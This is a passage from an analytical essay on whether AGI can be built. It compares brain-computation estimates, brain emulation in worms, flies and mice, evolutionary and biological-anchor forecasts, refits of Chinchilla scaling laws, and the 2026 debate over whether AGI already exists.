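For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate the answer. He measured computation in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication.

The most direct method is to count the brain's mechanisms. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives roughly 0.1 to 2 signals a second. If modelling the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, modelling them all takes between 10¹³ and about 10¹⁷ operations per second. A second method is to start with a part of the nervous system that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up the computation required to the whole brain. A third is to base the estimate on how much information parts of the brain send to one another.

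The remaining method starts from energy. Physical law requires at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit of information at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many useful operations per second.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that matching it would take more than 10²¹. A single modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵. However, the estimate assumes the right software, which nobody has written.

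Copying the brain's mechanisms could take much more computation. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives rough estimates of the computation needed for different models of a neuron, and the last column multiplies them by the brain's 86 billion neurons.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | For a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
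| Follows the electric currents through the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Also divides the cell into many compartments | 1 to 10 billion | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |

The level of detail therefore changes the amount of computation needed by a factor of up to ten million. The simulation also needs a lot of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each mouse neuron. At that rate, a human brain would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the best AI chips of 2025, which would also have to exchange signals very quickly. Large AI companies own far more chips than that, so for the models that need less computation, the obstacle is knowing what to put in the memory.

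### Worms, flies and mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate. It has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole animal, began in 2011. Its simulated worm can crawl but doesn't yet navigate by smell or temperature, or learn. A more detailed model from 2024, BAAIWorm, represents 136 of the neurons and controls a simulated body that zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Its builders lacked measurements of most synapses, so a computer adjusted the model's synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

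The map wasn't enough because signals often take routes that the wiring does not predict. Randi and colleagues found this by activating neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and watching how the others responded, which gave results for 23,433 pairs. This happens because neurons also release chemicals, including neuropeptides, that reach cells they have no synapse with. By late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

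Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections, yet both behave normally. A copy may therefore not need to get every connection right, but nobody knows which errors are harmless.

Wiring has been more useful in the fruit fly. In 2024, researchers finished mapping the whole brain of a female fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a simulation in which each neuron simply adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total is high enough. They fitted only one number, the strength of a synapse, which they assumed to be the same everywhere, and set it so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions were correct, including which neurons respond to a taste and what happens when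 an experimenter silences them.

This is an impressive result for such a crude model, but the tests concentrated on feeding and grooming, two circuits that biologists already understood well. The simulated neurons were silent unless stimulated, and the model had no body. It can predict which neurons take part in a reflex, but not what a fly will do over the next minute.

Lappalainen and colleagues filled in missing information another way. They built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect movement in film clips. The trained network reproduced known properties of real neurons, such as the direction of movement each type responds to most strongly. Knowing a circuit's function can thus partly make up for not knowing the strength of its synapses. This method would be hard to apply to a whole human brain, because nobody can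 list all its functions.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest volume of it that has been densely mapped is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the total, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers had already recorded some 75,000 neurons in that cubic millimetre while the mouse watched videos, so they can compare wiring with activity. Wang and colleagues used recordings of this kind, without wiring data, to train a neural network that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex will respond to new films. The network is a simulation by the definition above, and it covers a small part of the brain.

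Mapping a whole mouse brain would be expensive but looks possible. Recording all its neurons at once does not look possible, because light scatters too much to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Anyone who wants to emulate a mouse brain, let alone a human one, will have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and recommend solving it first in small animals, where researchers can measure what neurons do as well as their structure and chemistry.

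| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by late 2025 | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | All, in several individuals | About half |
| Fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2 per cent | 1 million, about twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth, mostly unchecked | A tiny sample, in hospital patients |

The cheapest recent brain maps, of young zebrafish, cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

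Even a detailed model that produces realistic activity may not work like the original, because different settings of the synapses and cells can give much the same result. This is a serious problem for neuroscientists who want to know how the brain works, but it could be an advantage for building AGI, since any setting that produces general intelligence would do. But the models so far have matched short stretches of activity or simple behaviour, and most don't learn. Nobody can tell from such a match whether a model would acquire a new skill.

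### Letting evolution find the design

Chalmers's other argument has two premises, that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that if evolution could do it, people will be able to do it before long. Engineers should be faster because, unlike evolution, they have some foresight. He accepts that someone could resist the second premise by holding that evolution needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck.

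Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this argument. In the first, the success of evolution, a blind process, shows that the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably find some solution. This version names no algorithm, and it needs some reason besides evolution for confidence in engineers. In the second, engineers rerun evolution on a computer, which makes varied copies of many candidate brains, tests them, keeps the more successful ones and repeats the process.

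Evolution was much better than trying designs at random. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Even 10⁴⁰ trials would be enough to test every possible genome only up to 66 letters long, and the human genome has about three billion letters. Evolution must have relied mostly on small improvements, and a computer rerunning it would have to reproduce the conditions that made this possible.

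Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to rerun evolution by counting neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, that makes 10²⁴, which they multiplied by ten to include all other animals. They then supposed that a computer simulates these 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year of running time. They estimated that this would require 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on the neuron model. The lower figure seems to be a slip, because the least demanding model they describe takes about one operation per second for each neuron, which gives 10³⁴. With that correction, the full run would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

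Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar calculation as part of a forecast of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the steps:

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at one time | 10²¹ | The number of tiny animals, assumed constant |
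| Operations per second for each | 10⁴ | The average ancestor, assumed to be like a tiny worm |
| Seconds since the first neurons | 10¹⁶ | About a billion years, rounded down |
| Total operations | 10⁴¹ | The product |

Larger animals hardly affect the result. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ operations per second do about as much computation as all the worms, but for nearly all of evolutionary history there were no people.

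The total depends heavily on the figure for each worm. A worm has 300 neurons, so 10⁴ operations per second allows only about 30 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues use 0.3 million to 4 million operations per second for a mouse neuron. If worm neurons needed as many, the total would rise to between 10⁴⁵ and 10⁴⁶.

Training runs are far below either figure. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, and the computation available for training has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would take around 10²⁶ operations, a million billion times fewer than 10⁴¹. At a trillion operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of current AI chips, 10⁴¹ operations would use as much energy as the world does in more than 100 million years.

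Cotra meant the figure as an upper bound, and engineers could surely do better than evolution. Much of natural selection favored traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they had no way to tell which. Reducing Cotra's figure by 5 orders of magnitude would leave 10³⁶ operations, still far out of reach, while reducing it by 25 would leave 10¹⁶, which one chip could perform in about ten seconds.

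### The world the animals lived in

The calculation counts only what happens inside nervous systems. Sempere objects that evolution selects animals by how well they survive in an environment, so a simulation would also need to include the environment that the real world already provided.

A reply in the discussion under *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor"* points out that if simulating the neurons takes 10²⁵ operations per simulated second, simulating the environment could take another 4 × 10²⁴ without noticeably changing the total. Shared among 10²¹ animals, that is 4,000 operations per second each, which might be enough for a very simple game but not for a realistic worm. BAAIWorm's body has 3,341 small blocks, and the program updates it 30 times a second. Even at one operation per block per update, the body alone would need 25 times as many operations as each animal's share, without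 any soil or food.

So the estimate holds only if an artificial environment that takes little computation to simulate is enough. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that such an environment would be better than a natural one, because engineers could design it to reward abstract reasoning and make the problems harder in small steps. They also suggest that the animals might play simple games for an enormously long time. Both ideas are reasonable, but an animal that evolves in a simple world may become very good at that world and nothing else, and nobody has described a set of games and shown that success in them leads to general intelligence.

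The environment serves as the data D in a sufficiency statement because it supplies all the information about which designs are good. Leaving it out is as serious as leaving out a language model's training data. The algorithm is also incomplete, because someone would still have to decide how the simulated genes describe a brain, how they mutate, and how a brain develops and learns during its life.

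### We could only have evolved where evolution succeeded

Even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who wonders how hard it was for intelligence to evolve will live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Because of it, people can't infer from their own existence alone that evolution usually produces intelligence.

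The evolution estimate does not include the δ from the sufficiency statement. It counts the operations in one successful run and leaves out any failures elsewhere. If evolution succeeds on one planet in a million, engineers who copied the process faithfully should expect to need about a million runs, which raises the estimate from 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁴⁷.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. For example, two theories might seem equally likely beforehand, one saying that intelligence evolves on every planet with life and the other that it evolves on one in a million. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. If only evolved intelligent beings count as observers, they all live on planets where intelligence evolved under either theory, so the theories remain equally likely. The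 Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour theories on which more observers exist. The first theory has a million times as many observers, so it becomes a million times as likely as the second.

The second approach is almost enough by itself to rescue the evolutionary argument. Its drawback is that anyone who accepts it and thinks there is any chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also looked for evidence that would count under the first approach.

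Other animals provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The selection effect guarantees that the ancestors of humans became intelligent, but it doesn't guarantee anything about octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If getting from simple nervous systems to this level took extraordinary luck, it is unlikely to have happened several times on one planet.

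All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so this evidence doesn't rule out that the first neurons were a fluke. None of the other lines reached human-level intelligence, though that may be partly because humans got there first and took over the planet. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution couldn't have extended to human level, just as a chess program isn't a starting point for one that holds a conversation.

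The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is also evidence of how many hard steps were needed. Suppose evolution had to pass n hard steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than Earth remains habitable. Among planets that pass them all before they become uninhabitable, the chance of finishing within the first fraction f of the habitable period is fⁿ. Earth may be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, with 1.1 billion left, so f is 0.8. The chance of finishing this early is 21 per cent for 7 hard steps, about 1 per cent for 20, and about 2 in 10 billion for 100. So there probably weren't dozens of hard steps.

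However, this limits the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. One step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit the timing. The case for AI is stronger because hard steps, if there were any, should be spread out over Earth's history, so at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If the hard steps were the first cell or the first neuron, engineers can probably skip them, since they already have working computers and fairly good models of neurons.

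### The dispute over biological anchors

Evolution was one of six "biological anchors" in Cotra's forecast. Another was the computation one brain does while growing up, which at 10¹⁵ operations per second for 18 years comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations. The largest training runs passed this total years ago. If that much computation were enough with any sensible algorithm, AGI would have arrived by the early 2020s. However, this anchor leaves out the computation evolution did to shape the brain a baby starts with.

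Cotra gave the most weight to anchors that combine the brain with what researchers know about neural networks. The formula is

training computation = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the model needs per second of experience. Cotra's central estimate for F was 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of adjustable weights, K and α describe how much more training larger networks need, and H is the number of seconds of experience needed to find out whether the model did well. H might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. The median result ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, mostly because H varied.

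In 2021 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the whole method was unsound. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010, and they hadn't appeared. According to *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky thought the prediction failed because Moravec had ignored training. The right figure for training should lie somewhere between that for a childhood, in which a well-designed brain learns as much as it can from experience, and that for evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance. This range runs from about 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the old calculations irrelevant, so he thought AGI would come sooner than Cotra's forecast of the 2050s.

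*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* defends much of Cotra's approach. By 2026 no completely new method had replaced the training of large neural networks, and more computation had kept producing better models. Cotra's main mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient each year. Putting the measured growth rates into a later version of the model moves its forecast to about 2030. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the date was too late, but events have not yet supported his reason for thinking so.

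This is a good defence of the forecast, but it doesn't show that the computation in any anchor would be enough for AGI. The growth rates were measured, but the estimate of how much computation AGI requires is still a weighted average of guesses. The faster progress in algorithms also supports part of Yudkowsky's complaint. If efficiency triples every year for six years, the computation needed for the same result falls about 700-fold, with no change in biology. The requirement depends on the algorithm, so engineers can't work it out from a count of neurons unless they use nature's algorithm.

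### Measurements and assumptions

The table sorts both plans by the parts of a sufficiency statement. Human performance supplies the tasks and the pass mark in each case.

| | Copying a brain | Rerunning evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | Scan and simulate, at a level of detail that nobody knows | Vary, test and select, with the genes and the tests still undesigned |
| Data D | Wiring measured in small animals, the strength and chemistry of most synapses unknown | An environment that nobody has specified |
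| Computation C | Measured numbers of synapses and signals, times an assumed cost per signal | Assumed populations and brains over a roughly measured time, with little or nothing for the environment |
| Chance of failure δ | Unknown, with no complete success in any animal | Unknown, with one success and an uncounted number of failures |

The biggest assumption about copying a brain concerns which biological details matter, and researchers could test it in a worm. They could activate every neuron, record how the others respond, and then add gap junctions, neuropeptides and other details to a simulation one at a time until it behaved like the animal. Haspel and colleagues proposed the experimental half in 2023 and expected it to take thousands of hours. A success would show which details matter in a worm, and repeating the work in fish and flies would show whether the answer changes with brain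 size. The luck involved in evolution is much harder to measure, because researchers would have to find other planets with life and count how many had produced intelligent life.

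## Whether trends and working systems can replace a theorem

AI companies train their largest models without a theorem that predicts the results. They rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of smaller training runs. A scaling law has most of the parts of a sufficiency statement, including an algorithm, an amount of data and an amount of computation. But it has not been proved, and it predicts only how well a model guesses the next piece of text, which falls short of general intelligence.

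### The formula of 2022

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the log-loss, a measure of the average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants from the fit, so A is not the algorithm here. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because people's next words are never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a limited network and limited text.

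The largest model in the study, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the original constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285), the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 1.92.

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Doubling the number of weights would reduce only the 0.09, by about a fifth.

The smaller runs suggested that developers had been making networks too large for the text they trained on, and that network size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Training Chinchilla also tested this. It used as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the weights and was trained on four times the text. It beat Gopher and several other larger models on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla had more than four times as many weights as the largest network in the fit, so the pattern held at least a little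 way outside the measured range.

### A floor nobody can see

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) got different constants from the same experiments. It put β at 0.366 instead of 0.285 and found that the original value of E was also significantly off. The exponents determine how to divide extra computation between weights and text. With a hundred times the computation, the original exponents imply using about 8 times the weights and 12 times the text, which contradicts the advice to increase both equally. The corrected exponents imply about 11 times the weights and 9 times the text, which is much closer to that advice.

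*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted the formula again to 217 of the runs. With N in millions and D in billions, the result is

L = 1.905 + 4.00/N^0.351 + 1.05/D^0.459.

For Chinchilla, this gives 1.905 + 0.080 + 0.038, or about 2.02. That is only 5 per cent more than the original formula gives, but the gap above the floor is about half as large, 0.12 instead of 0.23.

The floor is uncertain because no model has reached it, so researchers have to estimate where the curve will level off from the part that is still falling. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a computer starts from 4,500 combinations of the five constants, adjusts each one to fit the data better, and keeps the best. The fitted constants also depend on how errors are measured. In the 2026 refit, comparing logarithms of the losses instead of the losses themselves changes β from 0.459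 to 0.443.

People still use the formula despite these disputes. *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) applies it to networks unrelated to language, while noting that the original constants are disputed.

### Epoch AI's direct approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI used scaling laws to put an upper bound on the computation needed for AI that can do demanding human work. They called this the direct approach because it starts from measurements of AI models, not from brains or evolution. It works roughly as follows:

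1. Suppose E is the true unpredictability of human writing. Then L − E is the average amount of evidence per token available to an ideal judge, who knows both the human and the machine probabilities and has to tell a person from the machine.
2. The smaller this gap, the more text the judge needs. At a gap of 0.23 nats, about 20 tokens are typically enough to reach odds of 100 to 1.
3. Pick a kind of text whose production requires real ability, such as a scientific paper, and use the law to find a training run so large that a whole paper wouldn't give the machine away.
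4. Allow for the fact that human readers are much worse judges than the ideal one, and need more text.

If a machine can write papers that nobody can distinguish from a scientist's, the argument goes, it can do the scientist's thinking.

The table gives the bound for a 10,000-token paper and odds of 100 to 1, assuming six operations per weight per token and the best split between weights and text. The factor of 50 for a human judge is only an illustration.

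| Judge | 2022 constants | 2026 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10⁴¹ operations | 6 × 10³⁵ operations |
| Needs 50 times as much text | 10³⁰ operations | 2 × 10²⁷ operations |

Refitting much the same data lowers the bound for the ideal judge by a factor of about 200,000. It also reduces the text required for the less able judge, from about 5,000 times as many tokens as Chinchilla had with the 2022 constants to 18 times as many with the 2026 constants.

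The direct approach also assumes that a law measured on ordinary text applies to scientific papers, and that it still holds for runs at least a million times larger than those in the refit. The inference from writing to ability is also doubtful, because a paper about an experiment reports laboratory work, and a model could invent convincing results without being able to do that work. If so, the figure is an upper bound only for writing the paper, not for doing the research.

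Loss can be rigorously linked to ability, but the link is only useful when the gap is very small. If the gap adds up to g nats over a whole answer, the chance of any particular outcome, such as the answer containing a correct proof, differs from the human chance by at most √(g/2). When g is 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. For a 1,000-token answer, the gap would have to be 0.00002 nats per token, nearly 6,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's even with the 2026 constants. No theorem explains why language models became useful while their gaps were still far larger than this.

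### Equal loss, unequal ability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of modern AI's intelligence comes from training a good predictor of text, and that companies should track log-loss (also called log-perplexity) as a shared measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's because they were measured on different text.

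Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The lack of such predictions is the main gap in using scaling laws to support a sufficiency statement. Someone in 2022 could have made a reasonable guess at the loss of a model 100 times larger, but had no formula for predicting from that loss whether the model could prove theorems.

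The conversion isn't even one-to-one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it measures a model only as it stands at the end of pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. Loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve science problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

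| Model | Log-loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four but only the third most capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

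In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in models with public weights. Among reasoning models with equal loss, capability scores rose about half as fast over time as the scores of the best public models. The uncertainty range is fairly wide, from 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

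Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A sufficiency statement needs a lower bound, so this conclusion is more useful here than to anyone hoping to limit AI by limiting loss. But Kaplan's bound is a rule of thumb, and nobody can state in advance what ability a given loss guarantees.

Some researchers also fit the conversion to data, without a theory. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores for AI agents. Some of these predict the score directly from computation or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then the score. This gives a usable θ for a particular benchmark, but only if the benchmark already exists and models have been tested on it.

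### Less computation for the same result

A scaling law describes one training algorithm, and developers keep changing theirs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) put old and new models on a common scale by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. It estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 5 × 10²³ in three years.

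Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious factor of 3 for algorithmic efficiency. They multiply it by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for growing investment, then round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. They attribute most of the efficiency gains to many small improvements, with few large breakthroughs.

A single yearly factor is a simplification, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a design that saves 10 per cent in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient, so a developer who tested it only on small models might reject it.

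Kaplan's figures were a surprise because companies don't usually publish how much computation they use. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that surpassed every earlier model, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" means the largest models could have used more. Still, 10²⁶ is a ten-thousandth of the 10³⁰ in the direct approach's table, so if 10³⁰ is an upper bound, it is probably a very loose one.

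### Outside the fitted range

Each training run proves that a particular algorithm, with particular data and a particular amount of computation, produced a model with a particular loss. A smooth curve fitted to these runs is rarely far wrong between the measured points, but it proves nothing beyond them unless we also assume that whatever made the curve smooth will go on working. That assumption is needed because infinitely many curves fit any finite set of points, just as 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue with 10 or with 58.

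*Skaling* (2026) measured how quickly the predictions get worse outside the fitted range. On one collection of training runs, the 2022 formula's average error was about three times as large far outside the range as inside it, and on another, more than six times as large. On the first collection, the paper's own formula had about half the 2022 formula's error inside the range (0.41 against 0.77), but only slightly less far outside it (2.32 against 2.46). When fitted to a different selection of runs, it did much better far outside the range. So a close fit is weak evidence of a good extrapolation, and the choice of runs can matter as much as the formula.

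Trends over time can also change without warning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss on OpenAI's test data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss produced the acceleration. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but notes that the test set was small. If the acceleration is real, a forecast that extended the old trend from January 2026 would have predicted much too little progress.

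The capability index changed pace too. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of ability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that its index has risen 14 points a year since those models appeared, compared with 6 for other models.

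These surprises were all favourable, but others might not be. The error rate of Google's simpler quantum code fell steadily as the code grew, then levelled off because of bursts of errors that nobody had predicted. A scaling law could stop holding for a similar reason, such as a shortage of good text. The law is good evidence about the next training run and a reason to pay for it, but nobody will know the result until the run is done.

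### Building one would be enough

If someone built an AGI, its existence would show that AGI can be built. The Wrights showed that powered flight was possible in the same way, before anyone had a satisfactory theory of lift. The builders wouldn't need to understand why their method worked, and sceptics could test the machine without knowing the method.

Evidence from trends and working systems would still require an agreed test. If a system attempts 300 tasks chosen at random from the class T and gets them all right, people can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks in T. But nobody has a list of everything human intelligence can do from which to draw such a sample. Benchmarks are a poor substitute because their makers choose tasks that are convenient to mark, and developers know roughly what to expect.

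One successful training run also gives little information about δ, the chance that the recipe fails. At the same level of confidence, it is compatible with a recipe that works one time in twenty. A sufficiency statement about the training method would therefore need more runs. The claim that AGI can be built would not need them, because developers can copy the finished weights exactly.

### The argument that AGI already exists

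In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that artificial general intelligence already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main steps of their argument. Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

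Chen and colleagues then argue that machines should be judged the same way as people. People judge one another's understanding from accumulated evidence of conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside one another's heads. Chen and colleagues hold that language models now meet this standard, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

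The commentary also answers several objections. Language models don't set their own goals, but an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. They have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They need far more examples than children do, but a chess player who took ten years to become a master is as good as one who took one year.

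Readers of Daily Nous criticized most of these answers. Will Conner, who says he has no expertise, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. He thinks the comparison with the oracle needs far more detail and argument. He also objects that the alien example shows at most that something without a body can be intelligent, not that it can be *generally* intelligent.

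Part of the objection about goals is easy to answer. A program can prompt a model every minute, or give it a standing instruction to look for useful work, and the model will then act without waiting for a user. A long project also requires many smaller goals that nobody listed in advance. It is less clear whether a system that pursues only goals derived from someone's instructions has the autonomy that Conner means, and a test of ability might never show the difference.

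Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but call it an anthropocentric bias to include tasks that involve movement. They could avoid this inconsistency by restricting T to tasks people can do with a screen and a keyboard. That would still cover much human work, though not nursing or plumbing.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects behaviour as evidence of intelligence. He argues that a big enough lookup table could in principle give all the right replies without being intelligent. He grants that such a table wouldn't fit in the universe, but thinks the example still shows that good output isn't the same thing as intelligence. He compares AI with imitation fruit. A quick look is normally enough to identify an apple, but not if you know that many people have been making very good fakes.

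A model that has read thousands of exam papers and their answers should get less credit than a student for passing an exam. Solving a problem that nobody had solved is stronger evidence of ability, since there was no answer to copy.

### Lasting memory

The objection about learning is harder to dismiss. Language models can learn within a session, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, but they usually keep nothing when it ends. In a comment under Daily Nous' article, David Duffy compares this to Korsakoff's syndrome, which leaves people barely able to form new memories. He doesn't think such people stop being generally intelligent.

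The comparison with Korsakoff's syndrome partly supports Chen and colleagues. Someone with the syndrome can still use what they learned in the decades before it, and a model can use what it learned in training, but neither could start an unfamiliar job and become good at it over a year. Developers can give a model notes to read at the start of each session, which works well for facts and instructions. Researchers could measure whether notes can also replace the skill that an employee builds up through practice.

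Another complaint is that human experts can tell roughly where their knowledge runs out, while a model's mistakes are unpredictable. Researchers could test this by asking experts and models how confident they are in each answer, then comparing their stated confidence with their errors.

### What systems had done by late 2026

Genewein and colleagues list recent results that would have been hard to believe a few years earlier. An OpenAI system proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another run produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI also produced a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

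GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the main open problems in topology, by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. It also reported that the main result is proved in Lean.

The software results are on a similar scale. Genewein and colleagues mention the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. They also cite a system that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could give a user extra privileges, and drafted fixes for them.

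This record shows that language models can do more than repeat what people have already written. The new proofs may use methods from existing papers, as most human proofs do, but their results are new. Nearly all of the successes are on tasks where a computer can check the work by running a proof checker or a set of tests. They are weaker evidence about tasks that lack such a validator, such as advising a friend or managing a hospital. Published successes also leave out failed attempts, so they don't give a success rate.

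### Decoys

In the paper that introduced the Ingenia Theorem, van Rooij and colleagues called systems that seem human-like "decoys". The label makes one claim about performance and another about explanation, and the evidence so far affects the two claims differently.

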